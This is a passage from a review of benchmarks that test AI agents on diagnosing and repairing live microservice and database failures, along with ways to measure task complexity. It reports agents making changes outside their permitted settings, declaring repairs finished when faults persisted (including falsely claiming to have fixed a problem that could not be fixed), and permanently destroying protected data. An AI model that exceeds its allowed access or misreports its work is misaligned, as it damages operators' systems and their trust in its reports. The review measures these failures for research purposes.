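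### Correct answers without complete evidence

An agent can name the right cause without confirming it. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues listed the facts that would establish the cause of each incident. In one example, OnlineBoutique's currency service receives no traffic because of a label mismatch, and the relevant facts are:

- A: The service's address leads to no pods.
- B: The routing rule requires the labels `app=currencyservice` and `env=production`.
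- C: The pods lack the label `env=production`.
- D: A configuration file shows both the rule and the pods' labels.

The evidence is complete if the agent's tool calls have returned A and either D or both B and C. Wang and colleagues call this evidence closure. An agent that sees A and B and then submits the correct answer doesn't achieve closure, because it never checked the pods.

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique incidents and 29.4% of TrainTicket incidents. It was right in only 68% of incidents on each application, so almost half of its correct diagnoses lacked that evidence. In another example from the paper, an agent saw the response time of the product catalogue rise from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and correctly reported an artificial delay in the code without opening the source file, which contained a three-second pause. The list of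 allowed fault types probably makes such guesses easier.

The measure could be too strict if agents often confirm the cause in ways that the annotators didn't anticipate. Wang and colleagues therefore reviewed 100 cases in which one of three models gave a correct diagnosis without closure. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message without checking the underlying setting. In 22, it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. It had confirmed the cause by a valid route missing from the annotations in only five.

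The harness affected closure much more than accuracy. On TrainTicket, GLM-5.1 achieved closure in 38% of incidents in the simple loop and 81% in Codex, while its accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. The model could make most of the checks it missed in the simple loop, but it often stopped too early there.

### Noise and lingering failures in a live system

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object to using recorded incidents because an agent can't test a hypothesis by changing something and watching how the system responds. SREGym instead gives agents 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems. Each problem is a task in site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping running services healthy. The agent submits a written diagnosis and then repairs the system. A language model grades the diagnosis using nine yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95% of a sample of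 100. A program checks whether the repair has removed the fault and restored the system.

Clark and colleagues ran every problem with and without background noise. In the noisy version, the framework adds two random disturbances every five minutes, such as a crashing pod or dropped network packets. Each lasts two minutes and is unrelated to the fault. The table shows success rates without and with noise, over three runs per problem.

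| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Noise lowered diagnosis rates for every agent, by about 10 points in three of the four cases. Agents tended to assume that the first plausible anomaly was the failure they were looking for. Some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating. Repair rates barely changed, except for Stratus with Sonnet. An agent that misdiagnoses the fault can still see that its repair hasn't worked and try something else.

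This is one of the few matched comparisons among the benchmarks of 2026. The application, the fault and the number of services stay the same, and only the background activity changes. The lower diagnosis rates therefore come from working on a live system, not from having more services.

The type of fault made an even larger difference. Of the 90 problems, 77 are taken from older benchmarks or resemble problems in them, and 13 involve new kinds of failure. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, 70.5% of the similar ones and 28.2% of the new ones. Codex fell to 15.4% on the new problems and Stratus with Sonnet to 17.9%. With only 13 new problems, these scores are rough estimates. Claude Code's score on them rose to 48.7% when Clark and colleagues added noise, probably by chance.

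Some of the new problems are metastable failures, which continue after their trigger has ended. In one, the services of a hotel-booking application wait only 50 milliseconds for a connection and retry up to 30 times. The application is handling 3,000 requests a second when a short burst of other work occupies the processor. Connections then take too long, so every request times out and the services retry it. One second's requests could produce as many as 90,000 retries, enough to keep the system overloaded after the burst ends.

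No agent identified both parts of a metastable failure, which are the retry settings and the shortage of resources that makes them dangerous. Agents usually found the settings, which appear in the configuration and the traces. In one run, though, Codex found the shortage and then dismissed the settings as a side effect.

Other new problems have causes beneath the application, such as a disk that intermittently fails to return data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run of that problem and never suggested checking the disk. The drop on new problems therefore doesn't measure cross-service reasoning alone. Bi and colleagues found a similar pattern with Codex, which was 81.4% accurate when the cause was a service but 63.6% accurate when it was a machine.

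### Where investigations go wrong

Lu and colleagues studied 5,000 runs across nine harnesses and two models. They sorted the mistakes into three groups: the agent never gathers the decisive evidence, misreads it, or overrides it with unsupported reasoning. The table gives the most informative mistakes from the 154 failed runs in ThinkDepth.ai. A run can contain several mistakes.

| Mistake | Sonnet 4.6 (50 failures) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failures) |
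|---|---|---|
| Did not test the supposed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Did not check the resources of specific services | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Did not compare the data with normal operation | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Confused the two sides of a call | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Blamed the service with the most obvious anomaly | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
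| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |

Two of the most common mistakes concern the connection between services. For example, if `cart` records a slow call to `inventory`, either service could be responsible, and an agent that misreads which service a measurement describes will blame the wrong one. These mistakes are the most direct evidence so far that boundaries between services lead to errors, although an agent working on a single program can also confuse a function with its caller.

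Agents often missed these connections even when they named the right service. Lu and colleagues scored each agent's account of how the fault spread against the actual route, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sonnet's correct runs averaged 0.82 for identifying the affected services but 0.67 for identifying the links between them.

Sonnet averaged 38 rounds of queries in failed runs and 31 in successful ones, so giving up too soon does not explain the failures. It was better than Qwen at using what it found, following up on relevant evidence from the previous query in 54% of rounds, compared with 25% for Qwen.

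To see whether the mistakes also occur in successful runs, Lu and colleagues examined six harnesses on a second set of incidents. Failed runs contained an average of 3.3 different mistakes, and successful runs 0.7. The researchers then added prompts and tools that push agents to make the missing checks. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 points in all 14 combinations of harness, model and dataset they tried, so the missing checks probably caused some of the failures. However, confusion about the two sides of a call appeared in 11.8% of runs before the change and 13.6% after it, so gathering more evidence didn't help agents read it correctly.

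### How much of the difficulty comes from the tools

Many specialised diagnosis agents follow procedures their designers wrote in advance. Bi and colleagues compared five such published agents with three simple harnesses on their 90 incidents. One harness was Codex, another let the model write database queries, and the third gave the model a prepared package of evidence in a single call. Averaged over three mid-tier models, the simple harnesses ranked the true cause first in 65% to 77% of incidents. The specialised agents did so in 16% to 53%, and seven methods without language models did so in 6% to 39%.

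The `inventory` incident shows how a fixed procedure can fail. One specialised agent, FoA, matched the incident to a general procedure that does not include reading logs, and blamed `cart`. Another, mABC, followed the chain of calls but compared only services that were still receiving calls, so it never examined `inventory`. A statistical method that detects sudden increases ranked the fall in `inventory`'s traffic 372nd out of 373 measurements. GPT-6 Luna, which failed in both specialised agents, found the cause in all three simple harnesses.

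Across all incidents, GPT-6 Luna scored 69% in Codex and 11% in mABC, where it gave no answer for almost half. A low score from a specialised agent may therefore be a poor measure of how hard an incident is for the model it uses.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the specialised agents. Bi and colleagues had to rebuild three of them from their papers. FoA also normally receives the type of fault with the alert and uses it to choose a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld this information because it would have revealed too much of the answer. Even so, FoA beat Codex on one dataset of 12 incidents, by 72.2% to 66.7%.

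Stronger models did better in the simple harnesses, with GPT-6.1 Sol reaching 87.0% in Codex and GPT-6 Astra 86.7%. Astra still scored 82.2% when it received the prepared evidence in a single call and couldn't make its own queries. For a strong model, well-chosen evidence can apparently replace most of the search through the services.

### From a correct diagnosis to a valid repair

In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave language models evidence from 302 OnlineBoutique incidents and asked for both a diagnosis and a recovery action. The five models that also worked with retrieved reference material named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid action in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases, depending on the model.

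Most of the invalid plans used the wrong operation. For example, when one service can't look up another's address, a model may restart the service, which doesn't fix the lookup. Address-lookup faults account for 96 of the 302 incidents, and none of the five models produced a valid plan for any of them. For the other 206 incidents, the published rates imply that between 54% and 88% of the plans were valid.

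Five models failed completely on one group of faults, so the grading may be too strict. A fixed rule that received the correct diagnosis and chose a standard action also failed in 40.1% of incidents. About 30% of the models' invalid plans had a plausible operation but the wrong structure, such as a missing field. Qi and colleagues also ran one model's plans on a live cluster, and all 146 valid plans restored the system. But they counted only valid plans as successes, so this test can't show whether some of the plans marked invalid would have worked too. They also checked the system for only 75 seconds, which may be too short to catch the later failures that Incident-Arena tests for.

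The models in this study had to commit to a plan without seeing its effect. In SREGym, where agents can watch the system and try again, 68% to 89% of correct diagnoses led to a successful repair. They also repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs where their diagnosis was wrong. The two studies use different faults and models, but Clark and colleagues saw agents correct a wrong diagnosis after noticing that the failure persisted. A live system can therefore make a fault harder to diagnose but also help an agent repair it.

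## Incident-Arena: repairing a production system while it runs

A repaired system can look healthy at first and fail again later, for example when a restart brings back a bad setting. Incident-Arena, a benchmark from October 2026, tests for such failures by keeping traffic flowing during and after the repair. It has 20 tasks, and ten models attempted each one three times at every reasoning setting, for 3,000 attempts in total.

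### Three applications under load

Each attempt gets a new Kubernetes cluster running one of three applications:

| Application | Purpose | Tasks | Application pods | Benchmark pods | Kubernetes services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slack-spine | Team chat | 13 | 35 | 12 | 45 |
| Frappe | Business administration | 6 | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| Saleor | Online shop | 1 | 5 | 9 | 16 |

A "service" in Kubernetes is a stable network address rather than a program, and the last column includes the benchmark's own services. The number of application pods is therefore a better guide to a system's size.

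The application pods run the servers, background workers, databases, caches and queues that a company would run. The benchmark pods include a load generator that imitates users, the monitoring programs Prometheus and Loki, and the agent's own container. The constant load matters because 15 of the 20 tasks show no symptoms until traffic builds up. For example, a chat service with too few database connections works for a few users but stalls when many people send messages at once.

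Incident-Arena plants faults in three places. In 11 tasks the fault is in the configuration, such as a limit on database connections. In seven it is in the running state, such as Frappe's database becoming read-only. In the other two it is built into a service's image.

The agent works from its own container and can reach the application only through the interfaces the task provides. At the most restricted level, these are administrative controls and read-only monitoring. A task can also let the agent inspect selected pods through a shell, or edit and rebuild one service. The agent can't replace whatever looks wrong, as an engineer with full access to the cluster could.

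### Two conditions for success

The agent has an hour to repair the system and declare that it has finished. It passes if the repair is safe and service levels, such as error rates and response times, stay within set bounds under fresh traffic after the agent stops. A safe repair removes the planted fault and the damage, survives a restart, and changes nothing outside the permitted settings.

Suppose a chat service normally has 30 database connections and someone has reduced the limit to 4. With invented limits of 20 to 40 for an acceptable repair, the grader might reach these verdicts:

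| The agent's repair | Service levels | Safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts the service and leaves the limit at 4 | Fail when traffic builds up | Fail: fault still there | Fail |
| Sets 30 in the running process only | Pass | Fail: a restart restores 4 | Fail |
| Saves a limit of 500 | Pass | Fail: above the permitted range | Fail |
| Saves 30, but declares with a long backlog of messages | Fail | Pass | Fail |
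| Saves 30 and confirms that the backlog has cleared | Pass | Pass | Pass |

FDE-Bench rebuilds a system before grading it, so the unsaved change would fail there too. But the rebuild would also remove the backlog, so the last two repairs would get the same result.

In the builders' tests on all 20 tasks, a scripted reference repair passed every time and an agent that does nothing never passed.

Incident-Arena also describes a version of one Frappe task that no agent could repair, because an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. Each time, a test write to the database had happened to succeed before the fault returned. The grader rejected all 11 because it kept checking the service after the test write.

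In the main experiment, 2,129 of the 3,000 attempts (71%) met the service-level condition, but only 1,139 (38%) met both conditions. Grading only on whether users were being served again would have almost doubled the pass rate.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) found a similar gap on 12 infrastructure tasks. Agents passed 91.5% of checks that the system worked again, 80.9% of checks that the repair lasted, and 38.9% of checks that they had cleaned up afterwards. Not every task has all three kinds of check, so differences between tasks may explain part of the decline.

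### Results for ten models

Each pass rate below is an average over the model's reasoning settings. The ranges show how much the rate could change with a different set of 20 tasks.

| Model and harness | Pass rate | 95% range | Applied every reference action | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 59.0% | 43–74% | 70% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 54.0% | 39–69% | 74% | $2.00 |
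| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 44.0% | 30–59% | 60% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 39.3% | 26–53% | 66% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 37.3% | 24–52% | 59% | $2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 35.7% | 23–49% | 48% | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 30.7% | 20–42% | 50% | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 28.0% | 17–40% | 48% | $1.14 |
| Grok 4.7, Grok Build | 26.3% | 15–39% | 63% | $6.27 |
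| Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Code | 25.6% | 14–38% | 23% | $1.49 |

The best score for a single configuration is 64.3%, apparently for GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting. The counts by task show 36 successes in 60 attempts for that configuration, or 60%. Both figures would be right if the higher one leaves out four attempts, since 36 of 56 is 64.3%.

Claude Opus 5, which leads SWE-bench Verified with 97.0%, passed 36% of its attempts on Incident-Arena. This fits reading (a), that agents score lower on multi-service tasks, but these tasks also differ from bug fixes in almost every other way. Opus 5.5 applied the complete reference repair slightly more often than GPT-6 Astra but passed less often, so the difference in their pass rates comes from something other than finding the right actions.

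### Why attempts failed

The builders sorted 1,948 failures by cause. A failure can fit several descriptions, so they also assigned each one to a single class. In the last column, the counts for changes outside the permitted settings and for repairs that did not last are calculated from the shares published for each model.

| Failure | All that fit | Main class |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never declared that it had finished | 317 | 317 |
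| Agent changed something outside the permitted settings | 448 | about 427 |
| Planted fault or its damage remained | 809 | 170 |
| Repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 | about 517 |
| Agent declared while service levels were out of bounds | 756 | 466 |

The main results imply 1,861 failures, 87 fewer than this analysis, so the two probably use slightly different versions of the grading. Small differences between the classes are therefore not very reliable.

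Of the 439 forbidden changes with a detailed record, 261 were in a different part of the system from the fault. In another 57, the agent found the right setting but moved it beyond its limit.

The models failed in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.7 made forbidden changes in a quarter to a third of their failures, compared with about a tenth for the other three OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra more often ran out of time or steps. It did so in about 40 of its 300 attempts, so a longer limit could raise its pass rate by up to 13 percentage points. Muse Spark's score probably understates its skill, because over a third of its failed attempts ended without a declaration, and the builders attribute this to insufficient capacity from its provider.

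### The right actions, but no recovery

Agents usually started well, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 of the 2,967 attempts with a usable record (55%), they applied every action in the reference solution, but only 966 of those attempts (59%) passed.

Attempts that didn't include the full set of actions passed only 5.5% of the time. Some of these passes were probably valid repairs that the builders hadn't anticipated. On a task with a misleading storage volume, 27% of attempts passed, although only 3% followed the reference solution.

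On the 12 tasks with more than one fault, agents applied only part of the reference solution in 595 attempts and passed 15 of them (2.5%). They declared the repair complete in 549 of the 595. A plausible explanation is that fixing one fault clears an alarm, and the agent takes this as proof that the whole system has recovered.

Of the 672 attempts that failed despite the full set of actions, 340 failed only on service levels. In some of these, the agent declared the repair finished too soon, while a queue was still draining or a service was restarting. In most, service levels never returned to their bounds during the grading period. Waiting longer would not have been enough, because the fault had left a backlog or inconsistent records that the agent still had to clear. The Incident-Arena paper describes these failures as agents not knowing when to stop, though in most of them the agent had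 also not finished the repair. The figure of 340 may be too high, since the main results contain only 246 attempts of any kind that failed on service levels alone.

Another 329 of the 672 attempts failed a safety check. According to the builders, these agents undid their own success. In 38 cases, the agent had fixed the connection limit and then raised it too far. In 145, it moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. Some of those attempts may never have been successes, because the count of reference actions includes actions whose results the grader rejected. An agent that moved the job to the wrong time may have taken the right kind of action with the wrong value. If so, the 59% pass rate understates how often a fully correct repair works.

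Further changes did go along with failure. Agents that changed nothing more after the full repair passed 69.6% of the time, and those that made another change passed 53.0%. The time before the declaration shows an even larger difference:

| Time between last correct action and declaration | Attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
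| 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

The quickest agents did best, even though premature declaration was such a common failure. An agent whose repair has worked can see the service recover and stop, while one whose repair hasn't worked has a reason to keep looking. Task difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, because on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough attempts to compare, agents that declared the repair complete within two minutes did better than those that waited at least five. The average difference across the tasks was 20 points. But the state of the system can differ between attempts at the same task, so the delay itself may do no harm. The builders could test this by making some agents watch the system for ten minutes without allowing further changes.

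More reasoning made little difference. Eight models ran at the same five settings:

| Reasoning setting | Pass rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.2% | $1.46 |
| Medium | 40.0% | $1.76 |
| High | 40.2% | $2.23 |
| Extra high | 41.9% | $2.63 |
| Maximum | 43.8% | $3.38 |

The pass rate rose by 4.6 points from the lowest setting to the highest, while the cost more than doubled. With only 20 tasks, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 14. Incident-Arena reports that the benefit does not grow with complexity, but its figures suggest that it might. The highest setting scored 9.7 points above the lowest on tasks with several faults, but 3.1 points below it on tasks with one fault.

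### Does the architecture explain the difficulty?

The pass rate was 0.314 on tasks with several causes and 0.478 on tasks with a single cause. The builders warn against attributing this difference to the number of causes, because the application, the type of fault and its timing vary together. For instance, all six Frappe tasks have two causes and a fault in the running state.

The chat application has both single-cause and multi-cause tasks, so the two can be compared within one application. Its seven single-cause tasks averaged a 50% pass rate, and its six multi-cause tasks averaged 25%. Five of those six have two causes and one has three, so if each cause were fixed independently half the time, the expected average would be about 23%. By this rough measure, having several faults at once adds no difficulty beyond the number of repairs.

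One combination of faults suggests the opposite. Agents passed 72% of attempts at a badly timed maintenance job and 58% at a connection limit in the chat system's channel service. If success on one fault didn't affect the chance of success on the other, they would pass about 42% of attempts at both together. They passed only 23% on a task that combines the maintenance fault with a connection limit in the message service. The two connection faults are not identical, so the one in the message service may be harder to repair. To check this, the builders could use their ability to generate variants of faults to plant the same ones singly and together.

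Agents applied the full reference solution about as often on multi-cause tasks (54% of attempts) as on single-cause ones (57%, by subtraction). When they did, they passed 53% of the multi-cause attempts and about 68% of the single-cause ones. The difference in pass rates therefore came mainly from attempts in which agents took all the listed actions and the system still failed a check, rather than from failures to find all the faults.

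The size of the application doesn't predict the pass rate either. Agents passed 38.2% of attempts on Frappe, which has 10 application pods, and the same share on the chat application, which has 35. On two-cause tasks alone, they passed 38% on Frappe and 24% on the chat application, but the two applications have different faults and only five or six such tasks each.

The easiest and hardest tasks are both single-cause tasks in the chat application. In the easiest, a bad setting in a shared cache slows logins, unread counts and message sending. Correcting that setting restores all three, and agents passed 77% of attempts. In the hardest, the fault is in the component that orders messages, and agents passed 2 of 150 attempts. A fault there can leave duplicate or inconsistent records that stay in the database after the agent fixes the component. Damage that accumulates in a live system can therefore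 make a task much harder, even if the number of services stays the same.

### Many faults at once

An operator may also have to deal with a new incident before resolving the last one. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour into three applications with 11 to 41 services. On average, around six faults were active at any time. The harness called the agent every two minutes with the full history of alerts, and the agent had to work out which alerts belonged together, find each cause and repair it.

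The best system scored 41.3 out of 100, almost entirely for grouping alerts and finding causes. The system that repaired the most faults while they were still active, a set of fixed rules without a language model, repaired only 2.4% of them.

The schedule leaves agents little time to make a repair. Each fault disappears on its own after four to twelve minutes, and an agent gets at most 110 seconds per call. In one case, Claude Code found the right service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the harness rejected. By the time it rolled back the faulty version, the fault had almost expired. The models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were also mid-tier and ran on a budget of less than $8 per run.

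Kimi K2.5, in a simple harness, scored 38.9 in runs with five faults, 34.8 with ten and 25.4 with about 60. The share of faults it grouped, located and repaired fell from 16.7% to 6.7% and then zero. Overlapping faults seem to explain these declines, but Tian and colleagues point out that the shorter runs also used a different setup and schedule.

### One database can be enough

Benchmarks built around a single database system can help show whether live repair is hard without many services. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 faults in PostgreSQL databases with active workloads. An agent can query and change the running database, and it has to find the cause among thousands of measurements, application logs and other users' activity. Many faults have more than one acceptable repair, so the grader checks whether the database has recovered and whether the agent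 followed the safety rules. The researchers restored the database from a snapshot before every run.

Eight automated systems attempted each fault once, for 848 runs in total. Six were general models and two were specialised database agents based on GPT-5.5.

| Result | Automated systems, average |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 32.7% |
| Database recovered | 19.6% |
| Database recovered safely | 12.4% |

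More than a third of the recoveries were therefore unsafe. The best automated system safely repaired 19 of the 106 faults (17.9%), while human database administrators repaired 99 (93.4%). The administrators' success makes faulty tests or impossible tasks an unlikely explanation for the agents' low scores. With one run per fault, the best automated score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, far too small to explain the 75-point gap.

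The average safe pass rate fell from 19.6% on faults rated easy to 7.6% on hard ones. The ratings depend on how many diagnostic steps the reference solution needs and how complex the environment is.

Newer agents may do much better. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) puts each faulty PostgreSQL or MySQL database in a single container, where the agent can inspect and repair it while it runs. GPT-6 Astra in a simple harness had the best score, 56.24 out of 100, and most agents scored below 45. The score combines the database's performance after the repair with a language model's assessment of the diagnosis, so it is not a pass rate. Zhao and colleagues also chose faults that had challenged a reference agent, which would lower scores. Still, even with only one container, the best agent fell well short of a full score on a live system.

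Repairing a live system is difficult partly because a mistake in its database may be permanent. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open-weight models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database and data-storage systems. With default settings, the agents permanently destroyed protected data in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite but in none of 432 on Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before it deletes a table. In more than half of the losses, only a backup copy disappeared. The configuration of a single database can therefore determine whether a careless command ends an attempt or does no harm.

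## How benchmark complexity is measured and compared

In most of the comparisons so far, tasks with more services, repositories or causes usually also involved larger changes, different faults or stricter tests. To isolate the difficulty that a boundary between services adds, researchers need a separate measure of how much work a task contains, so that they can compare tasks that are otherwise alike.

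Two tasks from earlier sections show how much the choice of measure matters. The Django fix corrected a search pattern in two classes. The shop ticket needs corrections to two database queries, which we can assume are in the same file.

| Measure | Django fix | Shop ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 1 | 1 |
| Lines replaced | 2 | 2 |
| Places to change | 2 | 2 |
| Services running while the agent works | 0 | 3 |
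| Calls between the symptom and the code to fix | 0 | 1 |

The shop ticket is no more complex than the Django fix when measured by its patch, but the patch doesn't show the work of tracing the empty page to the API or comparing the API's code with the live table.

### Size and spread of the change

Patch size is a convenient measure because any benchmark with a reference solution already contains the data. Chen and colleagues used it to compare CrossSWE with two single-repository benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Bench ProMax. ProMax consists of large tasks curated by experts, including complex refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

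| Benchmark | Repositories to change | More than 10 files | More than 200 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 1 | 6% | 13% |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 1 | 30% | 32% |
| CrossSWE | 2 to 5 | 56.1% | 66.7% |

At least half of WideSWE's tasks also exceed each of these thresholds, since its medians are 13 files and 416 lines.

Such differences in size could produce a wide gap in scores even if repository boundaries had no effect. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks that change up to ten files and 50% of larger ones, however many repositories they involve. It would score about 78% with SWE-bench Pro's mix of sizes and about 63% with CrossSWE's. The 15-point gap would look like an effect of working across repositories. The same agent would score 71% with ProMax's mix, so comparing CrossSWE with ProMax instead would reduce the gap to 8 points.

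CrossSWE's patches are large partly because each patch includes changes to at least two repositories. If a 12-file task splits evenly between two repositories, only six files change in each. A comparison with single-repository tasks should still match tasks by total patch size, since the agent has to make the whole change.

Line and file counts have their own flaws. Renaming a function in 40 files is a larger change than the Django fix, but it may be easier. Reference patches can also contain more than a task requires. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, found that comments and documentation made up 33.8% of the lines in the reference patches of FeatureBench, a benchmark of feature work. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved tasks, its patches were generally smaller than the reference patches on FeatureBench but generally larger on FeatBench, a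 separate benchmark with a similar purpose.

Shayanfar and colleagues also measured how a change is spread. For a patch that touches n files, with p₁ the share of changed lines in the first file, p₂ the share in the second, and so on, they calculate its entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

A patch that changes 90 lines in one file and 10 in another has a normalized entropy of 0.47, while an even split between the two files scores 1. Ten equally edited files also score 1, so entropy is informative only alongside the number of files. Single-file patches score 0 by definition.

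Their second measure of spread, radius, is the share of a repository's folders that contain a changed file, either directly or in a subfolder. They designed it for single repositories, and it can mislead when a task has more than one. If a change reaches 10 of 100 folders in one repository, its radius is 0.10. If the task also changes 10 of 900 folders in a second repository, and we treat the two repositories as one, the radius falls to 0.02 even though the task has grown.

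### Services, required changes and distance

The number of services is easy to count but is a weak measure of the work involved. APEX-SWE's observability tasks run five services around a bug in one repository, and Incident-Arena's easiest and hardest tasks are in the same chat application. A more useful count would include only the services that the agent has to inspect, change or stay compatible with. It would include all three services in the shop ticket but only the frontend in the spelling-mistake version. Deciding which services to include takes some judgement, because agents can reach the same fix in different ways.

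Researchers can calculate an independence baseline for a benchmark that counts required changes and publishes the pass rate for each part. Among the benchmarks covered here, CrossSWE has the most careful count, based on a joint-necessity test, but the test applies only to the developers' own solution. The count also gives every change equal weight, so a new field name in one repository and a new storage system in another each count as one change.

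The distance from symptom to cause measures how hard a fault is to find, not how hard it is to fix. Its effect varies by agent, and in the TrainTicket incidents it mattered far more for Qwen3.5-Plus than for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Distance also doesn't account for how visible each step is. A cause five calls away is easy to find if every service logs which service failed it, but if the service in between returns an empty list with a success code, even a cause one call away can be hard to find.

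### Steps and tokens

The number of steps and tokens used depends on the agent as well as the task. With the same tasks and harness on CrossSWE, GPT-6.1 Sol read an average of 0.97 million tokens per task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read 17.54 million, 18 times as many. DeepSeek's runs were still slightly cheaper because its tokens cost less.

A long run can also be a sign of failure. In WideSWE, Wang and colleagues describe a task that required changes to Prettier, a code formatter, and to a parser it uses. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro planned both changes early on but made 769 requests to the model without ever editing Prettier. Judging difficulty by the number of requests would make this task seem extremely hard, although the agent may just have been stuck. The same measure would make a hard task seem easy if the agent gave up early.

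Steps are more useful for comparing two versions of a task with the same agent, or for checking whether a limit cut runs short.

### Human completion time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) used these times to define a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. They estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon for each model.

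METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If p is the chance of success and t the human time in minutes, the curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. For a model with invented values of a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, that is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the same model's horizon falls to about 26 minutes if 80% reliability is required.

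The curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

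The human times are also uncertain. METR typically has about four engineers attempt a task and averages the successful times, but for 29% of the 228 tasks it uses a time supplied by an expert instead. The times for long tasks are the least certain, and in its January update METR (2026) had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to a March research note from METR (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

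In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through to the final results. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, and would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. The doubling time matters most for tracking progress, but comparing single-codebase and multi-service tasks depends on how long each task takes, which is less reliable than the doubling time.

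Human time also doesn't show why a task takes a long time. A ten-minute wait for several services to rebuild lengthens the task for a person but may not make it harder for an agent. Some tasks are harder for models than their length suggests. METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

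The same update found that models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on tidy, automatically checked software tasks may therefore not carry over to messier work, such as repairing a live system from incomplete evidence. To compare the two by human time, researchers would need to time engineers on both kinds of task.

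### Which properties predict failure

Researchers can test which task properties correlate with failure instead of choosing one measure in advance. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, did this for 45,769 single-repository tasks. The agent was Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, with up to 100 steps and an average of 4.8 attempts per task. It passed every attempt on 49.8% of the tasks and no attempts on 32.5%.

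A statistical model was trained on 80% of the tasks to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once, then tested on the rest. It uses 54 properties of each task, all calculated without a language model. Thirteen describe the reference patch, 14 the repository and 27 the wording of the request. The model's accuracy is reported as AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen solved task a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

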